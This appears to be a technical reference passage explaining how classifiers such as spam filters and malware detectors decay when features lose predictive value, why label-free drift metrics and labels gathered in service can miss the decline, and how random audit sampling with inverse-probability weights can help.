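T-stability tracks a feature's frequency in malware and ignores its frequency in benign apps, so it measures only half of a likelihood ratio. If www.google.com had spread equally fast in both classes, the scores of both would have fallen together and the detector would have ranked apps as well as before. The average score of benign apps stayed steady, so this is unlikely to explain the decay as a whole, though it could apply to particular features. The slopes also come from the 2014 training apps, while the decay happened in 2015 and 2016. The values are forecasts of which features would do harm if the 2014 trends continued.

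### Limiting the weights

Angioni and colleagues tested the forecast by retraining the SVM with limits on the weights of the 100 features with the lowest T-stability. One version kept each of those weights between −0.8 and 0.8, a stricter one kept them between −0.2 and 0.2, and neither limited the other weights. If those features caused the decay, the limited versions should have somewhat lower recall than the unlimited SVM at first, while the features were still valid, and somewhat higher recall later.

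| Classifier | Recall at the start | Recall later |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 76.4% | 28.8% in month 16, 45.3% in month 21 |
| Cap of 0.8 | 69.4% | 43.2% in month 22 |
| Cap of 0.2 | below 70% | about 50–60% for most of the period, 35.8% in month 22 |

With the strict cap, the SVM's recall started more than six points lower than the ordinary SVM's but held up far better around month 16, when the ordinary SVM was missing seven in ten malicious apps. The cap did not stop the decay entirely. Because a detector can raise its recall simply by flagging more apps, malicious or not, the researchers also compared how well the three classifiers separated malicious from benign apps while flagging at most 5% of the benign ones. On this measure, the ordinary SVM started ahead but fell behind both capped versions by about month 10.

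The looser cap is harder to interpret. Only two of the twenty features that the paper lists had weights beyond 0.8 in the original SVM, so this cap would not have limited most of them, yet the classifier's recall started seven points lower. Some of the difference may come from the training procedure, since the capped classifiers were trained with a different one that ran for a fixed 2,000 steps. The paper does not include a classifier trained by that procedure without a cap, which would have shown how much the procedure contributed.

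### Whether malware writers did it on purpose

Angioni and colleagues infer that malware writers were adding benign cues to their apps and removing malware cues to avoid detection. The pattern is consistent with this explanation, since inserting a web address that the app never needs takes almost no effort.

However, researchers trained this SVM years after 2014, so malware writers at that time could not have been reacting to it. They could react only to the detectors of their own time, and would have changed these features only to the extent that those detectors relied on the same cues. The slopes also combine all malware, so, as with the spam averages, a change in the mix of families could have produced them even if nobody edited an app.

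In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (2023), Chow, Kan and colleagues examined the mix of malware families in an extension of the same data that runs to 2018. They trained an SVM on the first six months and compared it, for each later month, with an "oracle" that was also trained on half of that month's apps. For months when the oracle did much better, they looked at which malware it detected and the original missed. For simplicity, they kept only the five largest families.

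Two of the five families, Dnotua and Airpush, explained most of the drop. Giving the oracle the month's benign apps as well as the malware made little difference. Dnotua does not occur in the first six months. McNdroid contains 35 Dnotua samples from 2016 and 3,547 from 2017, which is probably the year LightGBM's performance collapsed. When Chow and colleagues added some Dnotua samples to the training set, the detector performed much better over the whole period.

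To test whether malware families changed over time, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the first six months of each family and tested it on that family's later samples. The classifiers detected 100% of the later samples from Revmob, 99% from Dnotua and 84% from Dowgin, but only 51% from Airpush and 37% from Kuguo. Dnotua changed little, so the decay it caused came from its arrival in the data. Airpush and Kuguo did change. Their developers may have been trying to escape detection, or they may have had ordinary reasons, such as switching to another advertising service.

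Dnotua came too late to have shaped slopes from 2014, but other families were growing then. One example involves the RevMob advertisement feature in the T-stability table. Its weight shows that the SVM treated it as a benign cue, but it was becoming more common in malware. Revmob is also the name of a malware family, and Chow and colleagues found that the address revmob.com was the most important feature for recognising it in every month they examined. Kamol and colleagues count 296 Revmob samples in 2013 and 2,391 in 2014. When a family grows eightfold, the features its samples usually contain become more common in malware too, so the cue would have spread even if the malware writers had not been trying to evade detection.

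The Dnotua samples also show that a feature can help identify one malware family even if it is useless for detecting malware in general. The address googletagmanager.com, part of a Google tracking and advertising service, appeared in 37% of malware and 39% of benign apps in the reduced dataset. Its likelihood ratio for malware as a whole was about 0.95, too close to 1 to help distinguish malware from benign apps. But it appeared in 89% of Dnotua samples, and the oracle relied on it heavily to detect them.

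Angioni and colleagues say that the domain needs more study to establish why these features cause the decay. Evidence of intent would require comparing, within single malware families, cues that detectors weight heavily with equally common cues that they ignore. This comparison was also missing for spam rules. The twenty published features cannot be used for it because the researchers selected them by the product of weight and slope, which excluded features that detectors ignore.

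## Why metrics computed without new labels can miss the change

Angioni and colleagues could trace a malware detector's decline because they knew which of the later apps were malicious. People who run deployed classifiers often get such labels late or not at all, so they watch internal metrics, which they can compute from the classifier's inputs, scores and parameters without new labels. All of these metrics can stay the same while a feature becomes less predictive.

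### The same inputs with different answers

Suppose a spam filter checks only whether a message contains spelling errors. It assigns messages with errors a 90% probability of being spam and all others 10%, and it flags anything above 50%. It receives 1,000 messages in each of two periods.

| Messages | Number in each period | Filter's spam probability | Spam at first | Spam later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
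| With spelling errors | 500 | 90% | 450 | 250 |
| Without spelling errors | 500 | 10% | 50 | 250 |

At first the filter classifies 900 of 1,000 messages correctly, flagging 450 spam messages and letting through 450 legitimate ones. Later it classifies only 250 spam and 250 legitimate messages correctly, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, which is no better than chance. The cue's likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1, and its evidence weight falls from 2.2 to 0. But the total amount of spam doesn't change, and the filter still flags 500 messages, gives the same scores, and has an average confidence of 90%.

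A more sophisticated internal metric would not help. Every internal metric is computed from inputs, scores and parameters that are the same in both periods, so it gives the same result. An alarm in the second period would have been just as likely in the first.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a developer knows exactly the old joint distribution P(x, y) and the new input distribution P(x). Without assumptions about the classifier, the developer can work out its new accuracy if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the kind of change, leaves only one possible new P(y|x). In the spelling example, both columns of spam counts fit the same inputs, so the accuracy could be 90% or 50%.

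An estimate can therefore be right under one assumption and wrong under another, even when the inputs fit both equally well. Suppose 700 of the next 1,000 messages contain spelling errors. If this is covariate shift, 90% of those messages are still spam, and the filter has a precision of 90% and a recall of 95%. If instead spam has become more common, but spammers and other people write as they did before, then 750 of the 1,000 messages are spam, precision is 96% and recall is 90%.

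### Most changes leave a trace

The spelling example depends on a coincidence, because the drop in errors in spam exactly offset the rise in errors in legitimate mail. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, spammers change their messages while legitimate mail and the class mix stay fixed. P(x) must then change, because it is the weighted sum of the two classes' distributions and only the spam distribution has changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns of evasion attacks that alter fraud patterns while preserving P(x). Attackers could preserve P(x) exactly only if the class mix or legitimate behaviour also changed in a way that offset their edits.

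Election posts about landslides, the hospital's new codes, the flu searches and the spread of HTTPS all also changed P(x). Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics*, interviewed engineers who had met similar cases. One ran a quality-control program that began to reject good motherboards because a new batch had a different height. Another found that a model had got worse because someone had moved the camera. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that label-free detectors rely on this pattern, assuming that P(x) and P(y|x) usually change together.

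Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a limit on how much such a trace can reveal. Let δ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of a whole batch of inputs. For a detector that uses only scores computed from those inputs,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + δ)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of old batches and the share of new batches that the detector identifies correctly. If the input distribution has not changed, δ is zero and the detector does no better than chance.

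Sanderink tested this on batches of 10,000 photographs. When blur and other corruptions changed the pictures, the average of the model's predicted errors identified the bad batches with an AUROC of 0.955. When only the correct labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500. In a separate test on a model that ranked up to 100 US stocks, similar averages separated good days from bad ones with an AUROC of about 0.55, while an index based mainly on how earlier predictions had turned out reached 0.72. The stock test covered only one model and one small set of stocks, but the comparison was possible because outcomes arrive within weeks.

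Even a clear change in a metric computed without new labels can have more than one explanation. As Haque and colleagues' malware detector decayed, it flagged a smaller share of both malware and benign apps. If 10% of apps were malware throughout, the share of all apps it flagged would have fallen from about 12% to 5%, which an operator would notice. But the share would also have fallen to about 5% if the detector had kept working as well as before and malware had dropped from 10% to 2% of apps.

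### Tests for a change in the inputs

The population stability index (PSI) compares the old and new values of one feature. The developer sorts the values into bins, and if pₖ and qₖ are the old and new shares in bin k, then

PSI = Σ (qₖ − pₖ) × ln(qₖ / pₖ)

A PSI of zero means the shares have not changed. By the rule of thumb in *Metric Hub* (2026), a value below 0.1 is a very slight change, 0.1 to 0.2 is a minor one, and above 0.2 is a significant one.

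PSI can be a poor measure of whether a feature is still valid, as the invented word from the beginning of this reference shows. If half of all mail is spam, the word occurs in 10.5% of messages at training, 1.5% in the second period and 2.5% in the third. Its PSI relative to training is 0.18 in the second period and 0.12 in the third. The index falls when the word changes from weak evidence of spam to evidence of legitimate mail, and it never reaches 0.2.

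A high PSI can also be harmless. If 800 of 1,000 messages contained spelling errors, and spam still made up 90% of those messages and 10% of the rest, the filter's accuracy would stay at 90% while the PSI reached 0.42. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) gives the extreme case of a feature that is pure noise, where a shift changes the data but should not affect performance.

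Two-sample tests check whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of a feature. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features at once, using similarities between items. In adversarial validation, the developer trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and treats its success as a sign of drift. All of these methods can detect a change in P(x), but none of them uses y. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark by Lukats and colleagues in which fully unsupervised detectors could not detect a change in P(y|x) unless P(x) also changed.

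When batches are small, PSI can raise frequent alarms even though nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features, drawing each day's batch from the original distribution. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, on 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300. Sampling noise causes these false alarms. With Singh's ten bins, a batch of 50 puts about five records in each, and chance alone then gives a feature an average PSI of roughly 0.18.

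Running more tests produces more false alarms. A monitor that tests 14 independent features daily at the 5% level will raise at least one false alarm on about half of all days. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which makes real changes harder to detect. Singh concludes that the correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the paper's full tables give the same counts with and without it. The KS test's counts, at most 0.4 days in 30, are also far lower than uncorrected tests on every feature should produce. The PSI result is easier to trust because it follows from the arithmetic.

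With very large samples, a test can detect changes too small to matter. *Label-Free Detection* reports a case from deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) discusses a proposal to test whether a change exceeds a chosen size, rather than whether there is any change.

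### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods skip the question of whether the inputs have changed and try to estimate accuracy directly. The simplest uses the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the class it chooses. If qᵢ is the confidence for item i and there are M new items, then

estimated accuracy = (1/M) Σ qᵢ

In the spelling example the estimate is 90% in both periods, which is correct at first and 40 points too high later.

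The method needs calibrated probabilities, so a classifier that is 90% confident should be right about 90% of the time. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that neural networks tend to be overconfident. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, chosen using old labelled data, before converting them into probabilities. Temperature scaling can't guarantee calibration on new data, and the spelling filter was already perfectly calibrated before the change. Checking whether a classifier is still calibrated requires new labels.

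Calibrated probabilities can also be used to estimate precision and recall. The monitoring tool NannyML does this with a method called confidence-based performance estimation. If a filter flags 500 messages and gives each a 90% probability of being spam, the expected number of spam messages among them is 450, so the estimated precision is 90%. In the second period of the spelling example, however, the true precision is 50%.

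Li and colleagues improve these estimates by calibrating each class separately. Classifiers trained mostly on one class are often overconfident about that class and underconfident about the rare one, so applying a single correction to both can make calibration worse for the rare class. Their tool, MOVAL, reduced estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks. The study covers 6,572 test settings across all its tasks, but it deals mainly with changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanning protocol at another hospital. A new protocol changes the image but not the patient's disease, so the tests provide little evidence about cues whose meaning has changed.

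Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC). The developer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of old labelled items below it equals the classifier's error rate on those items. The estimated error on new data is the share of new items below the same threshold. Garg and colleagues compared ATC with average confidence and two other methods. Difference of confidences estimates accuracy by subtracting any fall in average confidence from the old accuracy. The disagreement method trains two models on the same data with different random settings and estimates error as the share of items on which they disagree. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling.

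| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures, natural changes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, artificial corruption | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

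ATC was often accurate enough to be useful, but every method did much worse on subtypes missing from the training data. In malware detection, a new family such as Dnotua would be one of these missing subtypes.

ATC can sometimes track a failing proxy feature. Garg and colleagues analysed a classifier that relies on two features, one that always identifies the true class and a proxy that agrees with the true class only some of the time. When the features conflict, their contributions partly cancel and the classifier's confidence drops. As the proxy weakens, conflicts become more common, so the share of low-confidence items rises along with the errors, and ATC estimates the accuracy correctly. This works because the reliable feature still identifies the class, so P(y|x) for the whole input stays the same and only the mix of agreeing and conflicting inputs changes. The spelling filter has no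 second feature to conflict with the first. Even in the two-feature case, ATC overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature's range of values shrinks.

### When the estimate depends on the cause

Importance weighting uses old labelled items to estimate performance on new ones. Each old item gets the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

so items of a kind that has become twice as common count twice. Under covariate shift this gives the right answer, provided that the old data covers every kind of new input and the weights are accurate.

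*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the assumption fails, using a classifier that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, customers became less active. In another, a faulty join between two database tables recorded zero activity for a random half of the customers, though their behaviour had not changed. The results table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score. Optimal transport, the other method tested, matches new records to old ones and keeps the old labels, so it assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes have not.

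| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was almost perfect when customers' behaviour changed, but worse than doing nothing when the join failed. Before the fault, a customer with zero activity was likely to cancel. Afterwards, many customers with a recorded zero were active and had no plans to leave, so a recorded zero was weaker evidence that a customer would cancel. The shift in the activity figures looks much the same in both cases, so Leest and colleagues use data pipeline records, such as whether each join succeeded, to work out which kind of change to simulate. In their experiments, treating the two kinds separately generally improved the estimates. Their method still assumes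 that the true features predict the outcome as before, so it would not help if that relationship changed.

### Disagreement as a warning

An operator may only need to know whether a change is harmful. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, designed a monitor called D3M for this purpose. It generates many alternative sets of predictions that are plausible given the training data, and measures how far each differs from the classifier's own. For m new items, the disagreement rate of alternative k is

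(1/m) × the number of items on which alternative k and the classifier differ

D3M raises an alarm if the highest of these disagreement rates is unusually high compared with the rates on old data. The idea is that the alternative classifiers should still agree after a harmless change but disagree after a harmful one, because a harmful change brings inputs for which the training data supports several answers.

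The researchers tested D3M and seven other methods on changes known to reduce accuracy. The table shows how often four of them raised an alarm when given batches of 50 items. Like D3M, Detectron uses disagreement, while the two tests at the top check for any change in the inputs.

| Method | Heart disease, other hospitals | CIFAR-10.1 photographs | Tissue images, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
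| MMD with a learned similarity measure | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The disagreement methods were more dependable across the three datasets, though D3M's result on heart disease had a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to test for false alarms. A model trained on pre-2018 patients lost little or no performance in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, while other methods did so more often. When they trained a model on adults up to age 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell and all the methods detected the change.

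These are good results for a monitor without labels, but D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about the kind of change. In the spelling example, the alternatives would disagree equally often in both periods.

### Feature importance and attribution drift

Attribution drift is a change over time in the contributions that SHAP and similar methods assign to each feature. In a filter that adds up evidence weights, a word's contribution to a message's score is its stored weight if the word is present and zero if not. Monitoring attributions avoids the alarms that PSI can raise when a feature the classifier ignores shifts.

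Attributions measure how much a classifier relies on a feature, not whether the feature still predicts the class. The invented word's stored weight stays at 3.00, so its average contribution per message varies only with how common the word is. That contribution is 0.32 at training, 0.05 in the second period and 0.08 in the third. It is still positive in the third period, even though the word has become evidence of legitimate mail. In the malware tests of Kamol and colleagues, web addresses' share of the total attribution hardly changed while the detector's performance collapsed, so that share alone would not have alerted an operator.

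Knowing which feature a classifier relies on is still useful if that feature's distribution is also shifting. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) describes a model that relied too heavily on the number of home visits by healthcare professionals. As the number of visits shifted over the years, the model's scores changed drastically and its performance dropped severely. Two other models had milder changes in their scores. High reliance and a large shift together pointed to a real problem in this case, but confirming it required labels.

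A feature's importance can also change when developers retrain a classifier, because retraining changes the weights. Siirtola and Röning (2023), in *Feature Relevance Analysis to Explain Concept Drift*, used this to find bad training labels in a classifier that recognises activities such as walking and cycling from phone sensors. They trained one model on almost entirely correct labels and others on deliberately wrong ones, then compared the importance of 20 features. With completely random labels, the importance of every feature fell by 35% to 97%. Mixing up two particular activities produced different patterns, so the researchers could tell which mistake they had introduced.

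However, labels that were wrong equally often for every activity clearly changed the features' importance but had, in the paper's words, a "surprisingly small impact" on test performance. The researchers picked the telltale features by hand after seeing the effect of each mistake, so the method might not recognise a kind of error they had not planned for. It also can't be applied to a frozen classifier, whose weights never change.

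### Drift maps

A single drift figure for a whole dataset does not show where the change is. It can also be misleading when there are many features, because total variation distance never decreases as features are added, and many tiny differences can bring it close to its maximum of 1. Webb and colleagues therefore recommend drift maps, which plot the distance separately for each feature and for combinations of features.

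One drift map covers electricity prices and demand in two Australian states. Three of the five features were constant until 2 May 1997, when a trial of a national market began and all three started to vary. The map shows a sudden rise in drift at that point, mostly from those three features. The class label recorded whether the price had gone up or down relative to the previous day's average, and its distribution changed relatively little.

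In a dataset of airline flights, the inputs, such as airports and flight lengths, hardly changed from week to week at first and then changed substantially. The share of flights that arrived on time changed a lot at first and then hardly at all. If the distribution of inputs, P(x), stays the same while the distribution of outcomes, P(y), changes, then P(y|x) must have changed. An input monitor would have raised no alarms during the early weeks, when this relationship was changing, but would have raised them later, when the inputs changed.

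Maps of single features can miss a change in how features combine. *Analysis of Drifting Features* (Hinder, Jakob and Hammer, 2020) gives an example with two clusters of points, which are first at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) and later at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each coordinate keeps the same distribution, but the relation between them reverses. If one coordinate is the presence of spelling errors and the other is the class, this is a more extreme version of the spelling example.

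Hinder and colleagues also distinguish features that induce drift from those that merely change along with them. If someone heats a closed cylinder of gas, the temperature and pressure both rise, but the relation between them stays fixed, so the change in temperature explains the change in pressure. Formally, a set of features is drift-inducing if the distribution of all the other features, given that set, does not change over time. A smallest such set gives an analyst fewer features to investigate. These definitions are statistical and don't always identify a physical cause. For example, if two features determine each other exactly, either one can explain the other's drift.

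For a classifier with hundreds of drifting features, this could save a lot of work. Yang and colleagues built a visual tool for a similar purpose, which shows analysts where new data differs most from the training data so that they can label those items first. Neither method establishes that a drift-inducing feature is obsolete, because a feature such as temperature could cause all the drift in a dataset and still predict the class as well as before.

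Webb and colleagues do have a measure for the relation between features and class, which they call posterior drift. For each input x, it takes the total variation distance between the old and new P(y|x), then averages these distances according to how common each input is:

posterior drift = Σₓ [P_old(x) + P_new(x)]/2 × ½ Σᵧ |P_new(y|x) − P_old(y|x)|

In the spelling example, the probability of spam falls from 0.9 to 0.5 for messages with errors and rises from 0.1 to 0.5 for the rest. The probability changes by 0.4 in both groups, so posterior drift is 0.4, while input drift is zero. To calculate posterior drift, the operator has to know how many of the new messages in each group are spam, which requires new labels.

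## Why labels gathered in service can hide it too, and how random sampling helps

Using a classifier produces some new labels as a by-product. Users report spam that reached their inbox, analysts investigate flagged items, and cardholders dispute payments they did not make. These service labels can reveal an obsolete feature, but they can also hide one, because the classifier affects which items get a label and sometimes which label they get.

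### Most misses never get a label

Suppose 1,000 spam messages arrive each week, and a filter catches 950 of them. One of its main cues then becomes obsolete, and the filter catches only 700. Users report 10% of the spam that gets through, and the operator counts a message as spam if the filter caught it or a user reported it.

| Period | Caught | Missed | Reported | True recall | Apparent recall |
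|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 950 | 50 | 5 | 95% | 950/955 = 99.5% |
| After | 700 | 300 | 30 | 70% | 700/730 = 95.9% |

Recall has fallen by 25 points but seems to have fallen by less than four. The number of reports is a better warning because it rises sixfold, as the number of misses does. But it rises that much only if users keep reporting the same share of misses. If they report just 2% of the new spam, the number of reports goes from 5 to 6, and apparent recall is still 99.2%.

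Reporting rates probably do vary in this way. Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite, in *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale*, mention anecdotal evidence that users are more likely to report spam the more offensive they find it. Inoffensive spam could therefore get past the filter and also go unreported.

Service labels are also a poor way to find legitimate mail that the filter has blocked. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen write in *The War Against Spam*, an account of Google's e-mail filtering, that many users rarely or never report spam and that a large number hardly ever look in their spam folder.

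A blocked payment has no outcome, since nobody can dispute a charge that never went through. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes how this affected the payment company Stripe. A year after training its first fraud model, Stripe trained another with the same features and algorithm on newer data, and it performed much worse. The first model had blocked many of the fraudulent payments that the second one needed to learn from. Fraudsters had also adapted somewhat, but Manapat says that this doesn't explain such a large drop. Missing labels can therefore hide a classifier's decline, make it look worse than it is, or make its successor worse.

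### Labels arrive late

A cardholder may take anywhere from a week to two months to notice a fraudulent payment. Stripe allowed 60 days for disputes to come in, so a model it deployed at the end of December had last been validated on payments from October.

A fraudulent payment looks legitimate until a dispute arrives. Suppose a detector blocks 700 of 1,000 fraudulent payments, and half of the disputes over the other 300 arrive within a month. Recall calculated after one month is 700/850, or 82%, but true recall is 70%. The most recent period has had the least time for disputes to arrive, so a new decline looks smaller than it is. Measuring recall for every period after the same waiting time removes this distortion, but the operator still learns of the decline late.

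Malware labels can keep changing for much longer. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues submitted each of 14,423 new Windows files every day for over a year to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. Only 9.37% of the files had every one of the 65 engines keep its verdict unchanged from day 50 to the end of the study. Many of the changes were glitches, and more than half reversed the next day. Labels based on a minimum number of detections were more stable than individual engines' verdicts. Of the 115 research papers the team surveyed, 104 used a single snapshot of the results.

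A snapshot can also be out of date, because VirusTotal does not rescan its stored files unless a user asks it to (*Maat*, 2020). If the engines did not recognise a new malware family on the day of the scan, its samples may still be labelled benign long after the engines have learned to detect it. An ageing detector is likely to miss the same samples, and an evaluation against the old labels would count those misses as correct.

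### Labellers can rely on the same cue

If a filter and its users all treat clumsy language as the main sign of phishing, a fluent phishing message may fool them all. Nobody reports it, so the filter seems to have been right. Users can also mislabel legitimate mail. *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, a Microsoft patent (Rounthwaite, Goodman and colleagues, 2007), notes that people often forget they have subscribed to a free mailing list and label its messages as junk. If a filter treats the typical wording of newsletters as evidence of spam, these labels will seem to confirm it.

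Other detectors can share a cue too. McNdroid uses antivirus engines to label apps, requiring at least four detections for malware and none for benign apps. Kamol and colleagues call this a weak-label proxy and publish the raw detection counts so that others can try different thresholds.

Requiring four detections works well against independent mistakes. If 65 engines each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files independently, about 0.4% of harmless files would get four or more detections. If four of the engines always agreed, at least 1% would. Zhu and colleagues found that some groups of engines are strongly correlated and should not count as independent. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2021), which analysed 25 million VirusTotal reports, disputes the usual explanation that this correlation arises mainly because smaller vendors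 copy the labels of leading ones.

Shared misses are a bigger problem for measuring decay. If all the engines rely on a cue that new malware lacks, none of them detect it, and it enters the dataset labeled benign. A detector that relies on the same cue also classifies it as benign, and the evaluation counts this as correct. Kamol and colleagues could therefore have underestimated the decay.

Zhu and colleagues found evidence of such a shared cue by making files whose true class they knew. They used commercial tools to disguise the code of four ransomware programs, producing 120 new files, and ran each one to confirm that it was still malicious. They also disguised two harmless programs, as legitimate companies do to protect their code from copying. A threshold of 2 to 15 detections worked well when the harmless programs in the test were ordinary ones. With the disguised ones included, it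 was hard to reach 90% precision without losing half of the recall, evidently because some engines treated the disguise itself as a sign of malware.

This kind of test is more informative than checking how well a classifier can predict the labels, because wrong labels can also be easy to predict. *MH-1M* (2025), another Android dataset, recommends a threshold of four detections because a classifier trained and tested on the resulting labels performed best. If every engine relied on one cue, a classifier could learn that cue and get an excellent score even if the labels were wrong.

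### Retraining on the classifier's own verdicts

Users of Google's filter label only its mistakes, so developers have to take the other training examples from messages nobody has corrected. Taylor and colleagues warn that if fewer than half of recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it could enter the training data as legitimate mail. They use several rules of thumb to reduce the problem.

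Retraining on uncorrected verdicts can also preserve an obsolete cue, even when all the training mail is new. In the third period of the invented-word example, the word occurs in 100 of 10,000 spam messages and 400 of 10,000 legitimate ones. Suppose the filter flags all 500, users correct the labels on 10% of the legitimate ones, and every other message gets the right label. The training data then contains the word in 460 messages labelled as spam and 40 labelled as legitimate. Its apparent likelihood ratio is about 10.7, which gives an evidence weight of 2.4, so the word still counts as strong evidence of spam. Its true weight is −1.39, which is evidence that a message is legitimate.

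In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated repeated retraining of this kind using 31,269 intensive-care stays at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital that changed its record software in 2008. The model predicted which patients would die. The simulation assumed that if the model wrongly predicted a death, doctors would give the patient palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient would die. The false alarm would then be recorded as a correct prediction, and the next version of the model would learn from it.

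The researchers reset the threshold after each update, aiming to flag 20% of the patients recorded as survivors. They tested the model on separate patients whose labels the simulation had not changed. The logistic regression model flagged a growing share of the survivors in this group. Its AUROC stayed stable because it still ranked patients in roughly the same order, so an operator who watched only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

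A random forest trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated did better than one that the researchers updated every year with these altered labels. With clean labels, yearly updates were much better than none. Retraining on only the latest year had helped models recover from the hospital's software change, but it was one of the worst choices when predictions affected the labels. The method that makes a model stop relying on an old cue soonest can therefore also make it learn the classifier's own mistakes soonest.

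Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst case because it assumes that doctors always follow the model. When the simulated doctors followed it only some of the time, false alarms grew more slowly. A spam filter that trains on its own classifications is closer to the worst case, since every false alarm becomes a spam label unless a user corrects it.

In a follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of halving the number of false alarms that became labels: raising the threshold until the model made half as many, and keeping the threshold but correcting a random half of them. The model deteriorated considerably less with random corrections. Raising the threshold removes only the false alarms just above it, while random correction also reaches those with the highest scores. A heavily weighted obsolete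 cue is likely to cause high-scoring false alarms.

Evidence from a deployed model is less alarming. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. Its labels can be wrong in the opposite direction, because a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records if staff respond and save the patient. The researchers reviewed 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often this happened, then simulated retraining. The effect on the AUROC was less than 2% at each retraining, but it accumulated over time. Excluding patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate from the retraining data may help.

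### Drawing a random audit sample

A random audit sample avoids these faults if the operator draws it by a known random rule from both accepted and rejected items, and labels it independently of the classifier. Microsoft built such a system for Hotmail in the early 2000s. More than 100,000 randomly selected users agreed to take part. Every day, the system picked one random message sent to each of them and asked the user whether it was spam. Hulten and colleagues report that this produced more than two million labelled messages between April and June 2003.

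The system in the patent by Rounthwaite and colleagues selects messages before the filter can block them. If it selects one that the filter would have blocked, the user still receives a copy and votes on it. The labels therefore include both spam that the filter missed and legitimate mail that it would have blocked.

A random sample cannot expose an obsolete cue if the labellers rely on the same cue. They should not see the classifier's prediction or score, and where possible they should check the property that defines the class. For spam, they could look for a record that the recipient had signed up for the emails. For malware, they could run the program and observe what it does, as Zhu and colleagues did.

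Quality checks on the labellers can undo this independence. The patent suggests testing users with messages whose correct label is already known, which is sound. It also suggests discarding votes that disagree with a filter trained on other users' votes. If most users rely on the same misleading cue, this second check would discard the votes of those who don't.

### Weighting each item

The operator rarely samples all items at the same rate, so each one needs a weight. Let πᵢ be the probability of selecting item i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it belongs to the target class and 0 if not. The estimated number of target items is

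estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum covers the sampled items. An item with a 2% chance of selection counts as 1/0.02, or 50 items. It usually contributes nothing, because the operator usually does not select it, but on average it contributes 0.02 × 50 = 1, which is correct. This method is called inverse-probability weighting. It works only if every item has some chance of selection, because no weight can make up for a kind of item that never enters the sample.

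The same weights give recall and precision:

- recall = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ over flagged items ÷ Σ yᵢ/πᵢ over all items
- precision = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ over flagged items ÷ Σ 1/πᵢ over flagged items

Suppose a filter blocks 8,000 of 100,000 messages. The operator samples 2% of the blocked messages and 1% of the delivered ones.

| Filter's verdict | Messages | Sampled | Each stands for | Spam in sample | Estimated spam |
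|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 8,000 | 160 | 50 | 140 | 7,000 |
| Delivered | 92,000 | 920 | 100 | 30 | 3,000 |

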